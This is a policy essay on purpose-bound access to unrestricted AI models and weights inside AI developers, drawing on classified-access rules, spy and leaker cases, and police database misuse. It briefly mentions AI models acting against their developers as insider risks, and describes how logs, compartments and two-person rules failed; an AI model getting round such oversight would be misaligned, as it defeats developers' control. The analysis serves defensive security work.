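# Purpose-bound access to dangerous AI models inside the companies that build them

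## Insiders, dangerous models and access tied to a purpose

Under purpose-bound access, an organisation grants access for one stated task, limits it to what the task needs, and checks that it is used for that task. Intelligence services, police forces and hospitals have long used versions of this, because their trusted staff need material that they could also abuse. Companies that develop advanced AI now have the same problem. Their strongest models can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, and some staff have to work with those models, at times with the usual safety features switched off. The companies have to let these people do their jobs while making it hard for any one of them to use the same access for another purpose.

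An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, including employees, contractors and senior managers. Unlike an outside attacker, an insider doesn't have to break in, and much of what a dishonest insider does looks like ordinary work. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) adopts a definition that the White House issued in 2009, under which an insider risk materialises when someone misuses authorised access in ways that could damage national security, government operations or the protection of sensitive information. The paper extends the idea to AI models that act against their developers' intentions. Purpose-bound access predates that concern and deals with human insiders.

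### Weights and unrestricted models

A trained AI model is a set of very large files of numbers. Training starts with more or less random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's answers. The final numbers, called the model weights, determine how the model behaves. Although training a leading model takes enormous computing power, copying its weights takes only storage and a connection. Anyone with a copy can run the model on any sufficiently powerful hardware, without going through the developer's filters or appearing in its records.

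Few staff need the files that hold a model's weights. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that developers report separately on different types of access. Inference access lets a person send the model prompts and read its answers through an interface. Fine-tuning access lets a person train the model further, which changes its behaviour. Access to the weights gives a person the files themselves. Engineers need it to save and reload a model during training, or to install it on the machines that serve customers. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need it to trace the activity that the weights produce. Security testers may also try to steal the files to test the defences.

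An unrestricted model, commonly called "helpful-only", is a version without the usual refusals or filters. Developers train ordinary models to decline dangerous requests, and often add separate software that blocks dangerous exchanges. Without either protection, a model will attempt almost anything. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its published report on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic described a helpful-only version that existed during training and "does not include any safeguards". Developers can also remove only some of the safeguards. Anthropic later released a single model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, blocks high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards removed and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

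Staff need unrestricted models chiefly because refusals hide what a model can do. A tester who asks for a dangerous virology protocol and is refused learns about the refusal training, but not about how much the model could help someone who got around it. Anthropic therefore used a helpful-only snapshot of Mythos Preview in a virology trial, which Delaney and colleagues cite, that compared people using the snapshot with people using an older model and people without AI help. Anthropic also used helpful-only versions to measure raw ability at running influence operations, and did so again for the later Mythos 5.1. Safety researchers need many harmful outputs to train and test the filters that should catch them. Security teams want a model that won't refuse to attack the company's own software.

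Instructing an unrestricted model to help only with approved work may not be enough to limit its use. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* found that most of the helpful-only models it tested kept helping with harmful requests even when their standing instructions explicitly asked them to refuse, although they could follow other instructions. At least for models like these, the company has to enforce the limit outside the model, by controlling who can use it and for what purpose.

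### Copying a model and misusing it

Delaney and colleagues name two harms that an insider could do with an internal model, besides sabotaging the company's research. The insider could copy the weights and take them out of the company, or use the model without removing it, for a purpose the company forbids.

Theft takes a model out of the developer's control, so the new holder can train away the safety measures and use it on a large scale without leaving any record in the company's logs. Protection against theft therefore depends almost entirely on barriers that work beforehand. An insider who misuses a model needs no access beyond what the company has already granted, but each forbidden prompt still passes through the company's machines, so the company can record it, examine it later and cut the person off. These later checks help mainly by deterring misuse and stopping it from continuing.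 They come too late to prevent the first harmful answer, and one good answer, such as a working attack on a bank's software, may be all the person wanted.

American prosecutors have alleged milder forms of both kinds of conduct at AI companies. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged a Google software engineer with stealing over 500 confidential files containing AI trade secrets while he secretly worked for companies based in China. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) describes a case of alleged misuse. Federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an AI tool meant for employees to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to find out which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The tool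 was an ordinary office tool, not a helpful-only model, but if the filing is right, he didn't need a stolen password to misuse it.

### Why a role does not settle the matter

Companies commonly decide access by role, so a safety researcher can use the unrestricted model and a salesperson cannot. Suppose a safety researcher is assigned to measure whether the model can write a working attack on a web browser. On Tuesday she asks it for one, runs the attack against a test copy of the browser on an isolated machine and records the result. On Friday she asks for another and sells it. Her role, account and training are the same on both days, and a colleague comparing the two prompts might not be able to tell them apart. Tuesday's request is proper because it is for the assigned test, but she doesn't mention the test in either prompt.

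Legitimate work can also be mistaken for misuse. An evaluation of biological risk may require prompts that look alarming out of context, and a company that punished staff for writing them would soon put a stop to such evaluations. An employee's role determines whether they may use the model at all, but whether a particular use is proper depends on the task, so someone has to state the task before anyone else can check the use against it.

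### The chain of controls

A full system of purpose-bound access has seven parts, which apply to each request in a fixed order: eligibility, compartment, stated purpose, approval, log, review and consequence.

Eligibility rules, such as background checks and training requirements, determine who may request access at all. A compartment is a closed body of information or systems with its own list of admitted people, so someone on the list for a cybersecurity model may have no access to the biology model. Compartments follow the need-to-know rule, under which a trusted person sees only what a current duty requires. OpenAI's main code repository illustrates the lack of a compartment. Anyone who could access the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work, AsiaOne reported, citing five people familiar with the company's practices. OpenAI replied that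 much of its most sensitive work is stored separately under strict access controls, and that the main repository does not contain the model weights.

Eligibility and compartments determine which people get access, so they would let the researcher through on both Tuesday and Friday. The stated purpose is the first link in the chain that concerns a single use. For a database, it usually takes the form of a query justification, a written statement of the facts that make a particular search or use proper. "Safety research" would be a poor justification because it only repeats the researcher's role. A useful one names the evaluation, the model version, the kind of output the work needs and the date the work ends, all of which another person can look up.

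Prior approval requires a second person to consent before access takes place. The approver can refuse or grant less than the applicant asked for. The stricter two-person rule uses a technical or procedural control to prevent one person from completing a sensitive action alone. Urgent work sometimes cannot wait for either, so many systems include an emergency override that bypasses the normal check. The system records its use, and someone reviews it afterwards.

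The audit log records who accessed what, when and for what stated reason. Since nobody can read every entry in a busy system, reviewers often use audit sampling, which means examining only some of the logged accesses. How much they catch depends on the size of the sample and on reviewer sensitivity, the share of the improper accesses they examine that they recognise as improper. In a database, they look for noncompliant queries, which are searches that break the legal standard or the required procedure, whether by error or by intent. The consequence should depend on the cause, so someone who entered the wrong case number should be corrected, while someone who sold an exploit should lose access and probably be reported to the police.

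Each link depends on the others. Without stated purposes, a reviewer reading the log has no way to separate Tuesday's prompts from Friday's, and stating a purpose is only a formality if nobody compares it with the log. Proposals for AI companies have so far concentrated on parts of the chain. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* calls for companies, at a minimum, to log all internal use of their most advanced models, analyse the logs and follow up on concerning patterns. It is mainly about scheming by the AI, but the same records would also serve for checks on staff. Delaney and colleagues' list of evidence on insider threats includes role-based criteria, logging, the detection of unusual patterns and authorisation by several people for sensitive operations. It does not include a written reason for each access, which is the link the researcher's case depends on.

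### Why internal access matters now

Developers can usually use their best models before anyone else. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. Delaney and colleagues conclude from those dates that the model was used internally for at least six weeks before its announcement. The interval varies a good deal between models; by their account, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch.

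According to the system card, the model that staff had access to during those weeks, Mythos Preview, could autonomously discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws for which no repair yet exists, in major operating systems and web browsers in testing. Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review, its first, before opening the model to widespread internal use. The review was meant to provide assurance that the model would not cause damage when it interacted with the company's internal infrastructure. Even if the model behaved well, an employee might still direct it at someone else's systems, which is a separate risk.

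Other models have since reached similar levels of capability. At the start of September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first have access to its most powerful cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to withstand quantum computers, and to find a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

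The next announcement did concern systems in use. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, and said these posed no immediate threat to the public and no danger to the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography.

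These discoveries came out of legitimate testing, which the companies do to learn what a model can do before release and to give defenders time to act. An employee who had the same model and a private buyer could have looked for the same weaknesses, and would have had no reason to report them. The employee would not have needed to copy the model's weights, because the finding alone is valuable and fits in a short document. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings, and they are increasing safeguards on both their internal and commercial models to prevent them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Safeguards that apply to everyone will also stop the companies' own cryptographers from testing the next model. If a company exempts some staff, it needs a basis for granting the exemption and a way to check that they stay within its terms.

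Such checks take time, and the companies are racing each other. In a post that AsiaOne quoted, Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Companies under that pressure will soon drop a control that delays every experiment by a day, whatever its merits.

### A prompt and a database search

Outsiders know little about how staff use models inside AI companies. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) treats this lack of visibility as significant and says developers should disclose, among other things, roughly how many employees have access, which uses are prohibited and what rules bind staff. Until developers disclose this, the better evidence on authorised people who misuse their access comes from databases.

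A police officer's search of a database is fairly similar to a researcher's prompt to a model. Both users have a valid login and make a short written request that can be logged. A search for a person's name is proper if it is part of an investigation and improper if the officer is looking up a former partner, but the name alone does not show which. Police officers have run such improper searches in databases they were authorised to use. Narrowing access in advance helps only so far, because officers cannot predict which records a future case will need and researchers cannot list every prompt an evaluation will take. The organisation therefore grants broad access and then has to judge individual uses, most of them innocent, from a line of text and a stated reason.

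For model weights, the nearest older equivalent is a secret document kept in a guarded room. Staff do not consult a weight file one line at a time, and a single stolen copy of the whole file is a total loss. Governments developed rules for such rooms on who may enter and what nobody may do there alone.

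## Need-to-know, compartments and the two-person rule

In the United States, a person who works with government secrets needs a clearance, an official finding that they can be trusted with material at a certain level: Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. A clearance doesn't entitle them to read everything at that level. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, a person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need-to-know, meaning they need the information for a lawful and authorised government function. A Navy engineer with a Top Secret clearance may not read Top Secret reports about North Korean missiles unless her work requires them.

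For ordinary classified material, whoever holds a document usually decides whether a colleague needs it. This requires no paperwork, and it is awkward to refuse a colleague with the same clearance. For its most sensitive material, the government uses compartments, where officials decide in advance whether each person gets access. Intelligence compartments, known as sensitive compartmented information, have their own Department of Defense manual. Special access programs are another kind of compartment and mostly protect military technology and operations.

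Under the executive order, only a few senior officials, such as the Secretary of Defense and the Attorney General, can create a special access program. They must find that the information is exceptionally vulnerable or under exceptional threat, and that the normal rules would not protect it. They must also keep the number of programs to a minimum and review each one every year. Department of Defense (2013) rules limit access to the smallest number of people who can carry out the program.

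### From nomination to removal

The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) sets out how a person gains access to a special access program. Suppose a defence contractor wants one of its engineers to join a program on a new radar. She needs a clearance at the program's level and must be enrolled in continuous vetting, in which the government keeps checking on her between full investigations. Someone already in the program has to nominate her on a form that explains why she needs access, and she answers a questionnaire on matters such as foreign contacts.

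A security officer then checks the form and looks the nominee up in the clearance database. The officer can recommend a closer look but can't turn her down. Another official judges whether she needs the access, and an access approval authority makes the decision. If one of her answers raises a concern, security staff ask intelligence specialists about current threats before making a recommendation. If the approval authority refuses her, it must record the reason, and the nominator may try again with a fuller justification.

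Once she has approval, she must sign an agreement to protect the program's secrets before anyone briefs her. Someone from the program then tells her what it is protecting and how to handle it, which officials call indoctrination. Her name goes into a database, with a file that holds the approved request, the signed agreement, and records of her foreign travel and any security violations. Some programs also have quotas, which assign places by organisation and job. A reserve officer who works on the same program for a contractor takes up two places, so that officials can see which job each access is for and withdraw one without the other.

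Access is supposed to end when an engineer no longer needs it. A security officer then debriefs her, collects any material she holds and reminds her that the duty of secrecy continues. An absence of more than 180 days normally has the same result. Officials can also suspend her access, and must do so at once if she refuses a polygraph test. They have to notify her in writing, with a brief reason, and she can reply. For some programs, officials cannot deny eligibility to someone already in another program of the same sensitivity unless there is new information against them, but that person still has to show a need for access to the second program.

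The executive order also lets an agency head authorise emergency disclosure to people who are otherwise ineligible, in order to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The agency must keep the information disclosed and the number of recipients to a minimum, and promptly tell the office the information came from.

These procedures tie access to a purpose at admission, when somebody states why the engineer needs the program and other people agree. They do not require her to give a new reason each time she opens a file, whereas the FBI now requires one for some searches of communications intercepted under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. This may not matter much in a small program, where she needs most of the files. In a large one, a person whose work requires one file may be able to read a thousand others.

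### Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spent most of his career in Soviet counterintelligence. He spied for Moscow at intervals from 1979 to 2001 and revealed the identities of dozens of human sources. His information contributed to the execution of at least three of them. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2003) called him the most damaging spy in the bureau's history, but not a master spy. For example, he put KGB cash into a savings account in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters.

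Early on, while he was still on a criminal squad in New York with no counterintelligence duties, he spent hours in the closed file room reading Soviet espionage cases and worked out who some of the FBI's best Soviet sources were. The need-to-know rule should have kept him out, but nobody controlled or monitored access to the room.

By the late 1990s, the FBI had lent Robert Hanssen to the State Department as a liaison officer. The job was unsupervised and took a few hours a day, and the FBI had given him a desktop computer connected to its Automated Case Support system. He made thousands of searches there for sensitive material unrelated to his work. He also searched for his own name, his home address and the places where he left packages for the Russians, to check whether anyone was investigating him. In the spring of 1999 he came across the FBI's search for a mole in American intelligence.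 Hanssen was the mole, but the FBI suspected a CIA officer, and Hanssen learned that officer's name within a day.

He had earlier hacked into colleagues' hard drives, but these searches required no such skill. Route Fifty's *FBI study* (2002) quotes a separate inquiry that found he had opened thousands of files with only his ordinary rights in the system. Headquarters staff could easily override the restrictions on sensitive cases, whether or not they had a need-to-know. Agents had meant to keep the mole hunt out of the system because they didn't trust its security, but many of the documents ended up there anyway through poor training and simple mistakes.

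The only remaining control was the audit log, which could record searches. Hanssen would have struggled to explain why he kept looking up his own address, but the FBI reviewed the log only when it had an allegation against someone, and it had none against him. Colleagues had noticed that he was careless with secrets, and a technician once found password-breaking software on his computer. Hanssen said he had needed it to connect a colour printer. Nobody recorded the incident in his personnel or security file.

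The FBI identified Hanssen in late 2000 from information it had received, not from its own records. It offered him a senior post at headquarters so that agents could watch him there, and arrested him in February 2001. Hanssen told investigators that if he had thought the risk of detection very great, "I would never have done it." A convicted spy's account of his own motives deserves some suspicion, but he did break off contact in 1991, soon after the start of a mole hunt that he knew about. He may also have stopped because the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time. Asked which measure would have deterred him most, he named a serious check of his finances.

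Weak compartments also made the spy harder to find. In 1986 the FBI learned that Moscow had arrested its two most important KGB sources, and it set up a team to find out how they had been exposed. Document controls were poor and staff had ignored need-to-know, so the team could not establish which FBI employees had access to the two cases, and it investigated none of them. A later joint inquiry with the CIA listed 40 CIA employees with access to the operations lost in 1985 and 1986, including Aldrich Ames, who was spying for Moscow. The inquiry made no comparable list of FBI employees.

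Repairs were slow. When the inspector general reported in 2003, the audits relied on the agents in charge of each case instead of independent reviewers, and every counterintelligence agent at headquarters could still open every case in the division. Four years later, according to GCN (2007), the inspector general found in a follow-up that system security had improved but some of the work was incomplete.

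### Manning, Snowden and Teixeira

Hanssen sold secrets to a foreign government and had good reason to stay hidden. The three best-known American leakers since then were easier to find because they wanted other people to see what they had taken.

Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had authorised access to classified files, as *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* notes. Her work concerned the war there, but the Secret-level network she used also gave her access to cables from American embassies all over the world. On that network, need-to-know depended largely on users not opening what they didn't need. In 2009 and 2010 she copied hundreds of thousands of documents, many of them onto rewritable discs at her work computer, and passed them to WikiLeaks. No technical control stopped the copying, and it raised no alarm. The authorities found out because she told a hacker she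 had met online, who reported her.

Edward Snowden worked for contractors of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. As a system administrator, he had privileged access, meaning more control over a system than ordinary users have. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) reports that he took about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013. The limits on privileged access, and a rule that only designated staff could move data with removable media, should have made this difficult. But as Motherboard reported, the NSA did not have a reliable list of who had privileged access or who was allowed to move data this way. The public learned who had taken the documents when Snowden named himself in a newspaper interview in June 2013.

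Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit. The job required a Top Secret clearance, which also let him read intelligence unrelated to that work. He shared some of it with friends in an online chat group. The Air Force inspector general examined his unit separately from the criminal case, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit* (2023).

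In this case people did notice. CBS News reported in *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"* that the watchdog found Teixeira alone responsible for the leaks, but also found that members of his unit had enabled them by not supervising his access properly and had failed to act properly after at least four security incidents. Superiors had told him to stop taking notes on intelligence and looking into it so deeply, but they left his access in place. The unit had also given its support staff intelligence briefings that went beyond their jobs, which made it harder for anyone to tell him he had no need to know. The Air National Guard later took action against 15 people.

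The FBI arrested him in April 2023, after the documents had spread from his chat group to more public parts of the internet. The chat company's account records helped agents identify him. Once there was a leak to investigate, the government's own logs showed that he had opened one of the leaked documents, and that he had searched classified reports for the word "leak" on the day the story broke. Hanssen had made much the same kind of search, which a routine review could look for.

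The four first came to light through an informant, an online acquaintance, the leaker himself and the spread of the documents, rather than through an access list or a routine log review. All four had passed the clearance process, and all took material well beyond what their duties required. A stricter background check might have caught one of them, while a check on what each was reading, and why, would have had a chance of catching all four if somebody had been willing to act on it.

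### The two-person rule

Snowden and Teixeira both maintained computer systems, and need-to-know is a poor fit for that work. An administrator needs access to a system's files to keep it running, even if he never needs to know what is in them. If an organisation cannot remove that access, it can at least stop him from using it alone.

The best-known two-person rule protects nuclear weapons. The American military requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must know enough about the task to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step by the other. In the control centres for land-based missiles, the launch switches are too far apart for one officer to turn them all. Under a two-person rule, a dishonest insider must either recruit or deceive the second person. Deception is much easier when the second person doesn't understand the work. For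 example, a guard who lets an engineer into a server room and waits by the door probably can't tell whether the engineer is making a repair or stealing something.

The two-person rule can also protect an organisation from a person who locks it out. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* includes the case of Terry Childs, the principal network engineer for the city of San Francisco, who in 2008 refused to give up control of parts of the city's network. He had set up the system so that only he held the passwords. Requiring a second administrator would have been inconvenient on most days, but it would have prevented the dispute.

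After Snowden's disclosures, the NSA began Secure-the-Net, a set of 40 measures to tighten its internal security. One was a two-person rule for data centres and server rooms. The agency's director wanted all 40 finished by June 2015. That month, the agency told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34. Congress then asked the Defense Department's inspector general to check. The auditors chose seven measures on privileged access that they considered high-risk, and visited four sites between January and July 2016.

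| Measure | Auditors' finding |
|---|---|
| New system of tiers for administrators' access | Implemented |
| Count of administrators, with removal of unneeded privileges | Implemented |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly implemented |
| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly implemented |
| Technology to oversee privileged users' activity | Not effectively implemented |
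| Fewer users with privileged access | Not effectively implemented |
| Fewer people authorised to transfer data on removable media | Not effectively implemented |

The two-person rule controlled entry to the server rooms better than it controlled what people did inside. Sites followed consistent procedures for authorising entry, but at three of the four sites, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment in the rooms. One of two people could therefore reach a server while the other was looking elsewhere. The NSA had no guidance on who should hold the keys, and it did not sufficiently oversee people once they were inside.

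A rule about access to rooms also doesn't constrain an administrator who logs in from his desk. The NSA had other measures for that, but it had not extended two-stage authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, to all of its high-risk users, or fully installed the technology for monitoring privileged users. Even if it had extended two-stage authentication to all of them, that would only have confirmed Snowden's identity. The NSA would have had to monitor what he did with his access to discover that he was copying files he didn't need.

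The NSA's attempt to reduce the number of privileged users went worse. Before June 2013 it had listed them in a manually kept spreadsheet, which it could no longer produce when the auditors asked. After the breach, it revoked privileged access from a group of users and required each to reapply with a written justification. This was a sensible start because it made people explain why they needed access. But the NSA did not do the same for the remaining privileged users, and it treated the resulting number as a reduction when it should have used it as the starting point for one. From then until May 2016, the number kept rising.

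Much the same happened with the people authorised to move data on removable media. The list of their names had become corrupted in the months before the breach, so officials had only an estimate of how many there were, which they admitted was unsubstantiated. In January 2014 they required everyone to reapply. They received fewer applications than the estimate, so they recorded the measure as complete. Over the next 12 months the number of authorised people rose steadily. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) pointed out that the public version of the audit is heavily redacted. The redactions cover the counts, so readers can't tell whether the increases were large or whether the agency's work justified them.

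The NSA told the auditors that it had acted quickly after an emergency and that its layers of defence had greatly reduced the risk, though no measure could remove it entirely. The auditors agreed that some risk would always remain, but objected that the agency had no overall plan and no way to measure whether a step was complete. They also objected that, in some instances, staff had written the internal report on a step only after declaring it finished. They recommended, among other things, that the agency grant privileged access on consistent grounds, based on the needs of the mission, and periodically check how many people needed it.

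This evidence comes from a single decade-old audit of seven measures at four sites. Still, the NSA had strong reasons to succeed, because it had just suffered one of the largest leaks in American history and Congress was watching. A company that puts a two-person rule on the servers that hold its model weights should expect similar trouble with keys, remote logins and access lists that grow back after being trimmed.

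### The case for sharing

Compartments also keep information from people who would put it to good use. The 9/11 Commission made this case in its 2004 report with the example of Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two of the hijackers on the plane that hit the Pentagon. By March 2000, the CIA had information that Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had an American visa and that Hazmi, his associate, had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not put them on a watchlist until August 2001. An FBI agent investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of an American warship then asked to join the search for Mihdhar. A colleague told him he couldn't because she thought the rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations forbade it, but the commission concluded that she had misunderstood them.

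The commission's objection to need-to-know went beyond these mistakes. The principle depends on someone knowing in advance who will need a piece of information, which is impossible in a search for an unknown plot. It also rests on the assumption that the harm from disclosure outweighs the benefit of sharing. Officials have a personal incentive to act on that assumption, because they risk punishment for revealing too much and seldom suffer for revealing too little. The commission wanted a culture of "need-to-share", with networks that officials could search across agency boundaries.

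Manning's leak became the standard argument against wider sharing. Manning, a junior analyst in Iraq, had access to embassy cables partly because the government had set out to share more information after 2001. Once the leak was public, the State Department disconnected its cable database from the military's network. The push to share was still affecting internal security in 2016, when the NSA listed "need to share versus need to know" in its response to the audit as one of the policy changes that had transformed the demands on its computer systems.

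The commission proposed wide access with supervision, so Manning's case is weaker evidence against its proposal than it seems. It wanted agencies to write reports that shared the facts without identifying the source. Users could request more detail, and the network would grant or refuse access under set rules and record every query. Manning had wide access with no effective check on bulk copying. National standards from 2012 call for monitoring user activity on all classified networks, but Teixeira still kept reading material outside his duties for months.

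Even the hunt for Hanssen partly supports the commission. The FBI shared too much with Hanssen, but it also withheld information from people who might have helped catch him. It did not keep the CIA informed about espionage investigations outside the CIA, including the case of Earl Pitts, an FBI agent who had spied for Moscow. The inspector general found that this had undermined the effort to identify Hanssen.

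The objection is strong for an analyst trying to connect scattered facts, and much weaker for an engineer with an assigned task. An AI company usually knows which evaluation a researcher is running, so it can specify in advance what access the evaluation needs. It is less likely to know which colleague on another team would spot a flaw in the results, but that colleague may need only the findings, not access to the model.

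### The cases nobody can count

The cases of Hanssen, Manning, Snowden and Teixeira are little help in estimating how often compartments fail. An insider becomes a famous case only by getting past the controls and then being discovered. The four cases therefore leave out people whom the rules stopped or deterred, and most prevented misuse leaves nothing to investigate. Judging need-to-know by these cases alone would make it look worse than it is.

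The known cases also leave out insiders who were never caught, which makes the controls look better. Hanssen went undetected for more than twenty years. The FBI arrested him two months before his mandatory retirement, and without the information that arrived in late 2000, he might well have left with his reputation intact. The known cases probably include too many people who published what they took, since publication starts an investigation, and too few who passed it quietly to a single buyer.

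Since nobody knows the size of either missing group, the cases can't be used to calculate a rate of success or failure. They are better evidence of how particular controls fail, such as when nobody reads a log or passes on a warning. An organisation's report that it has found no misuse is only as reliable as its search. In September 1987, the FBI team that had been unable to work out who had access to the two lost KGB sources said in its final report that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. Hanssen, who was spying for the KGB, had returned to headquarters the month before as a supervisor in the Soviet Analytical Unit.

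## How police misused databases they were allowed to use

A police officer who stops a car can find out within seconds who owns it and whether the owner is wanted. American officers get this information from state driver and criminal-history databases and from the FBI's National Crime Information Center, which also covers missing people, sex offenders and suspected gang members. Officers log in with a personal account and type a name or plate number. They are allowed to search only for police work, and agencies warn them that auditors may check their searches and that they could be fired for misuse.

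Police databases can't just block improper searches, because an officer could have a legitimate reason to look up the same person. Peggy Bell, who ran Delaware's criminal justice information system, pointed out that an officer's "ex-wife's new boyfriend" might come into contact with the police.

### Counts of punished officers

Bell was speaking to reporters for the Associated Press' *Across US, Police Officers Abuse Confidential Databases* (2016), the broadest attempt to count such misuse. The reporters sent records requests to all 50 states and about three dozen of the largest police departments. For 2013 to 2015, they found more than 325 instances in which someone who had misused a database was fired, was suspended or resigned. In more than 250 others, the person received a reprimand, counselling or another lesser sanction, and in over 90 the agency did not specify the discipline.

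The reporters called their total an undercount. Some departments produced no records, and some states refused to release theirs or admitted that they did not track misuse comprehensively. Florida reported about 400 violations involving its driver database in 2014 and 2015 but did not report how it had punished anyone. The total also includes some minor matters, such as officers who checked their own car registration, and some people whose agencies were punishing them for several things at once. It is therefore a minimum for the amount of discipline, but a less exact minimum for the amount of serious abuse.

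The number of cases also can't be turned into a rate of misuse. The FBI's system alone handled an average of 14 million transactions a day, so dividing the cases by the searches would give a tiny number, but it would measure how often agencies punish misuse, which depends on how hard they look for it. Carol Gibbs, a database administrator with the Illinois State Police, told the Associated Press that if an agency's officers made 10,000 queries in a month, her office had no way to know whether they were improper unless somebody complained.

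California has better records because its agencies must report their misuse investigations to the attorney general every year. *California's AG Investigates Cases of Police Database Misuse* (Governing, 2019) reports 1,002 confirmed cases in ten years. They led to 82 resignations, 86 firings and 125 suspensions, but only 54 criminal cases. Governing says more than 1,000 workers were involved, but the number is probably smaller. In 2018 the city of Glendale reported 25 violations after investigating one person, and Chula Vista reported 38 from one investigation. If the state counted each violation as a case, those two investigations produced 63 of that year's 149 cases.

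Denver's totals are much lower. In its *2015 Annual Report*, the Denver Office of the Independent Monitor, a civilian watchdog, argued that the police department's usual reprimands for database misuse did not reflect how serious it was and might not deter it. The department had punished 25 officers since 2006, according to CBS News, and prosecutors had charged none of them. The harshest penalty was a three-day suspension, which the officer received because of earlier, unrelated discipline. City officials disputed the report and said improper access could get an officer fired. According to Nextgov's *Denver Police Officers Consult Criminal Database for Dates, Other Personal Issues*, a police spokeswoman said the department investigated only after a complaint. The figure of 25 therefore leaves out any officer whose target never found out or never complained.

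### Minnesota's wider search

In the year to June 2012, more than 11,000 law enforcement users looked up over 1.4 million people on Minnesota's driver-record website. State investigators found that 88 of these users had misused it. For *Law Enforcement's Use of State Databases* (2013), the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor tried to look beyond complaints by examining the audit log, and judged that over half of the users had made searches that "appeared questionable".

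The auditors flagged users who had looked up anyone with their own full name or surname, and users who had searched disproportionately for people of one sex. The first pattern could mean that an officer was checking on relatives, and the second that he was looking up women he found attractive. Both also have innocent explanations. Johnson is a common surname in Minnesota, so an officer with that name will stop other Johnsons, and a detective who investigates gangs may search mostly for men. The test would also miss some clear misuse. An officer who twice looked up an ex-girlfriend with a different surname, among hundreds of routine searches, would not be flagged.

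The audit shows only that at least 88 of 11,000 people, or 0.8 per cent, misused their access. The larger figure is neither an estimate of that share nor an upper limit on it. The auditors could see who had searched for whom, but such records seldom show why. They thought local police chiefs were better placed to judge, since chiefs know each officer's shifts and duties. They also found that some people were still logging in with usernames from jobs they had left.

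### Licence plate readers

Driver records give officers a home address, while automated licence plate readers, roadside cameras that record passing cars, show them where a car has been. The largest American supplier, Flock Safety, has more than 120,000 cameras and 140,000 active users. In *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), The Washington Post reported that authorities had brought charges or accusations of plate reader misuse against at least 50 officers, 46 of whom used Flock's system. The reporters worked from police and court records, and local news had already covered many of the cases.

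Some of the officers searched obsessively. The police chief of Braselton, Georgia, looked up the cars of a former girlfriend and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times, often between midnight and four in the morning. State agents arrested him in November 2025, and he died before trial. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* lists allegations involving even more searches. In one case, a grand jury indicted a Texas officer over more than 10,000 searches for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew.

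The institute is a law firm suing San Jose and Norfolk over their plate readers, so it has a reason to want a long list. Its wider *IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) contains 279 incidents, but these include camera errors and wrongful stops as well as misuse by officers. Flock's defenders say the number of offenders is very small. David Ulevitch, a partner at one of its investors, told The Washington Post that the misuse was "truly a nonissue", and that the officers had faced discipline or charges thanks to Flock. Fifty officers would be about one in 2,800 of the company's users.

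That fraction has the same weakness as the earlier counts, and cases in Georgia suggest how much it may leave out. Christopher Ingraham, who investigates these cases for the Institute for Justice, said in The Daily Signal's *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* that he believed Flock had introduced its new auditing tool there first, which would explain why so many Georgia departments were firing several officers at a time. The institute lists at least seven employees of the sheriff in Hall County, Georgia, who resigned or lost their jobs over Flock searches in August and September 2026. It seems more likely that someone had started checking for misuse than that it had suddenly become so common there.

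### Why officers searched

Current and former partners are the most frequent targets in the known cases. In 26 of the 50 cases The Washington Post analysed, investigators said officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, the exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. One Kansas lieutenant used Flock to track his estranged wife and found the day-care centre whose location she had hidden from him out of fear. He pleaded guilty to stalking and computer crime.

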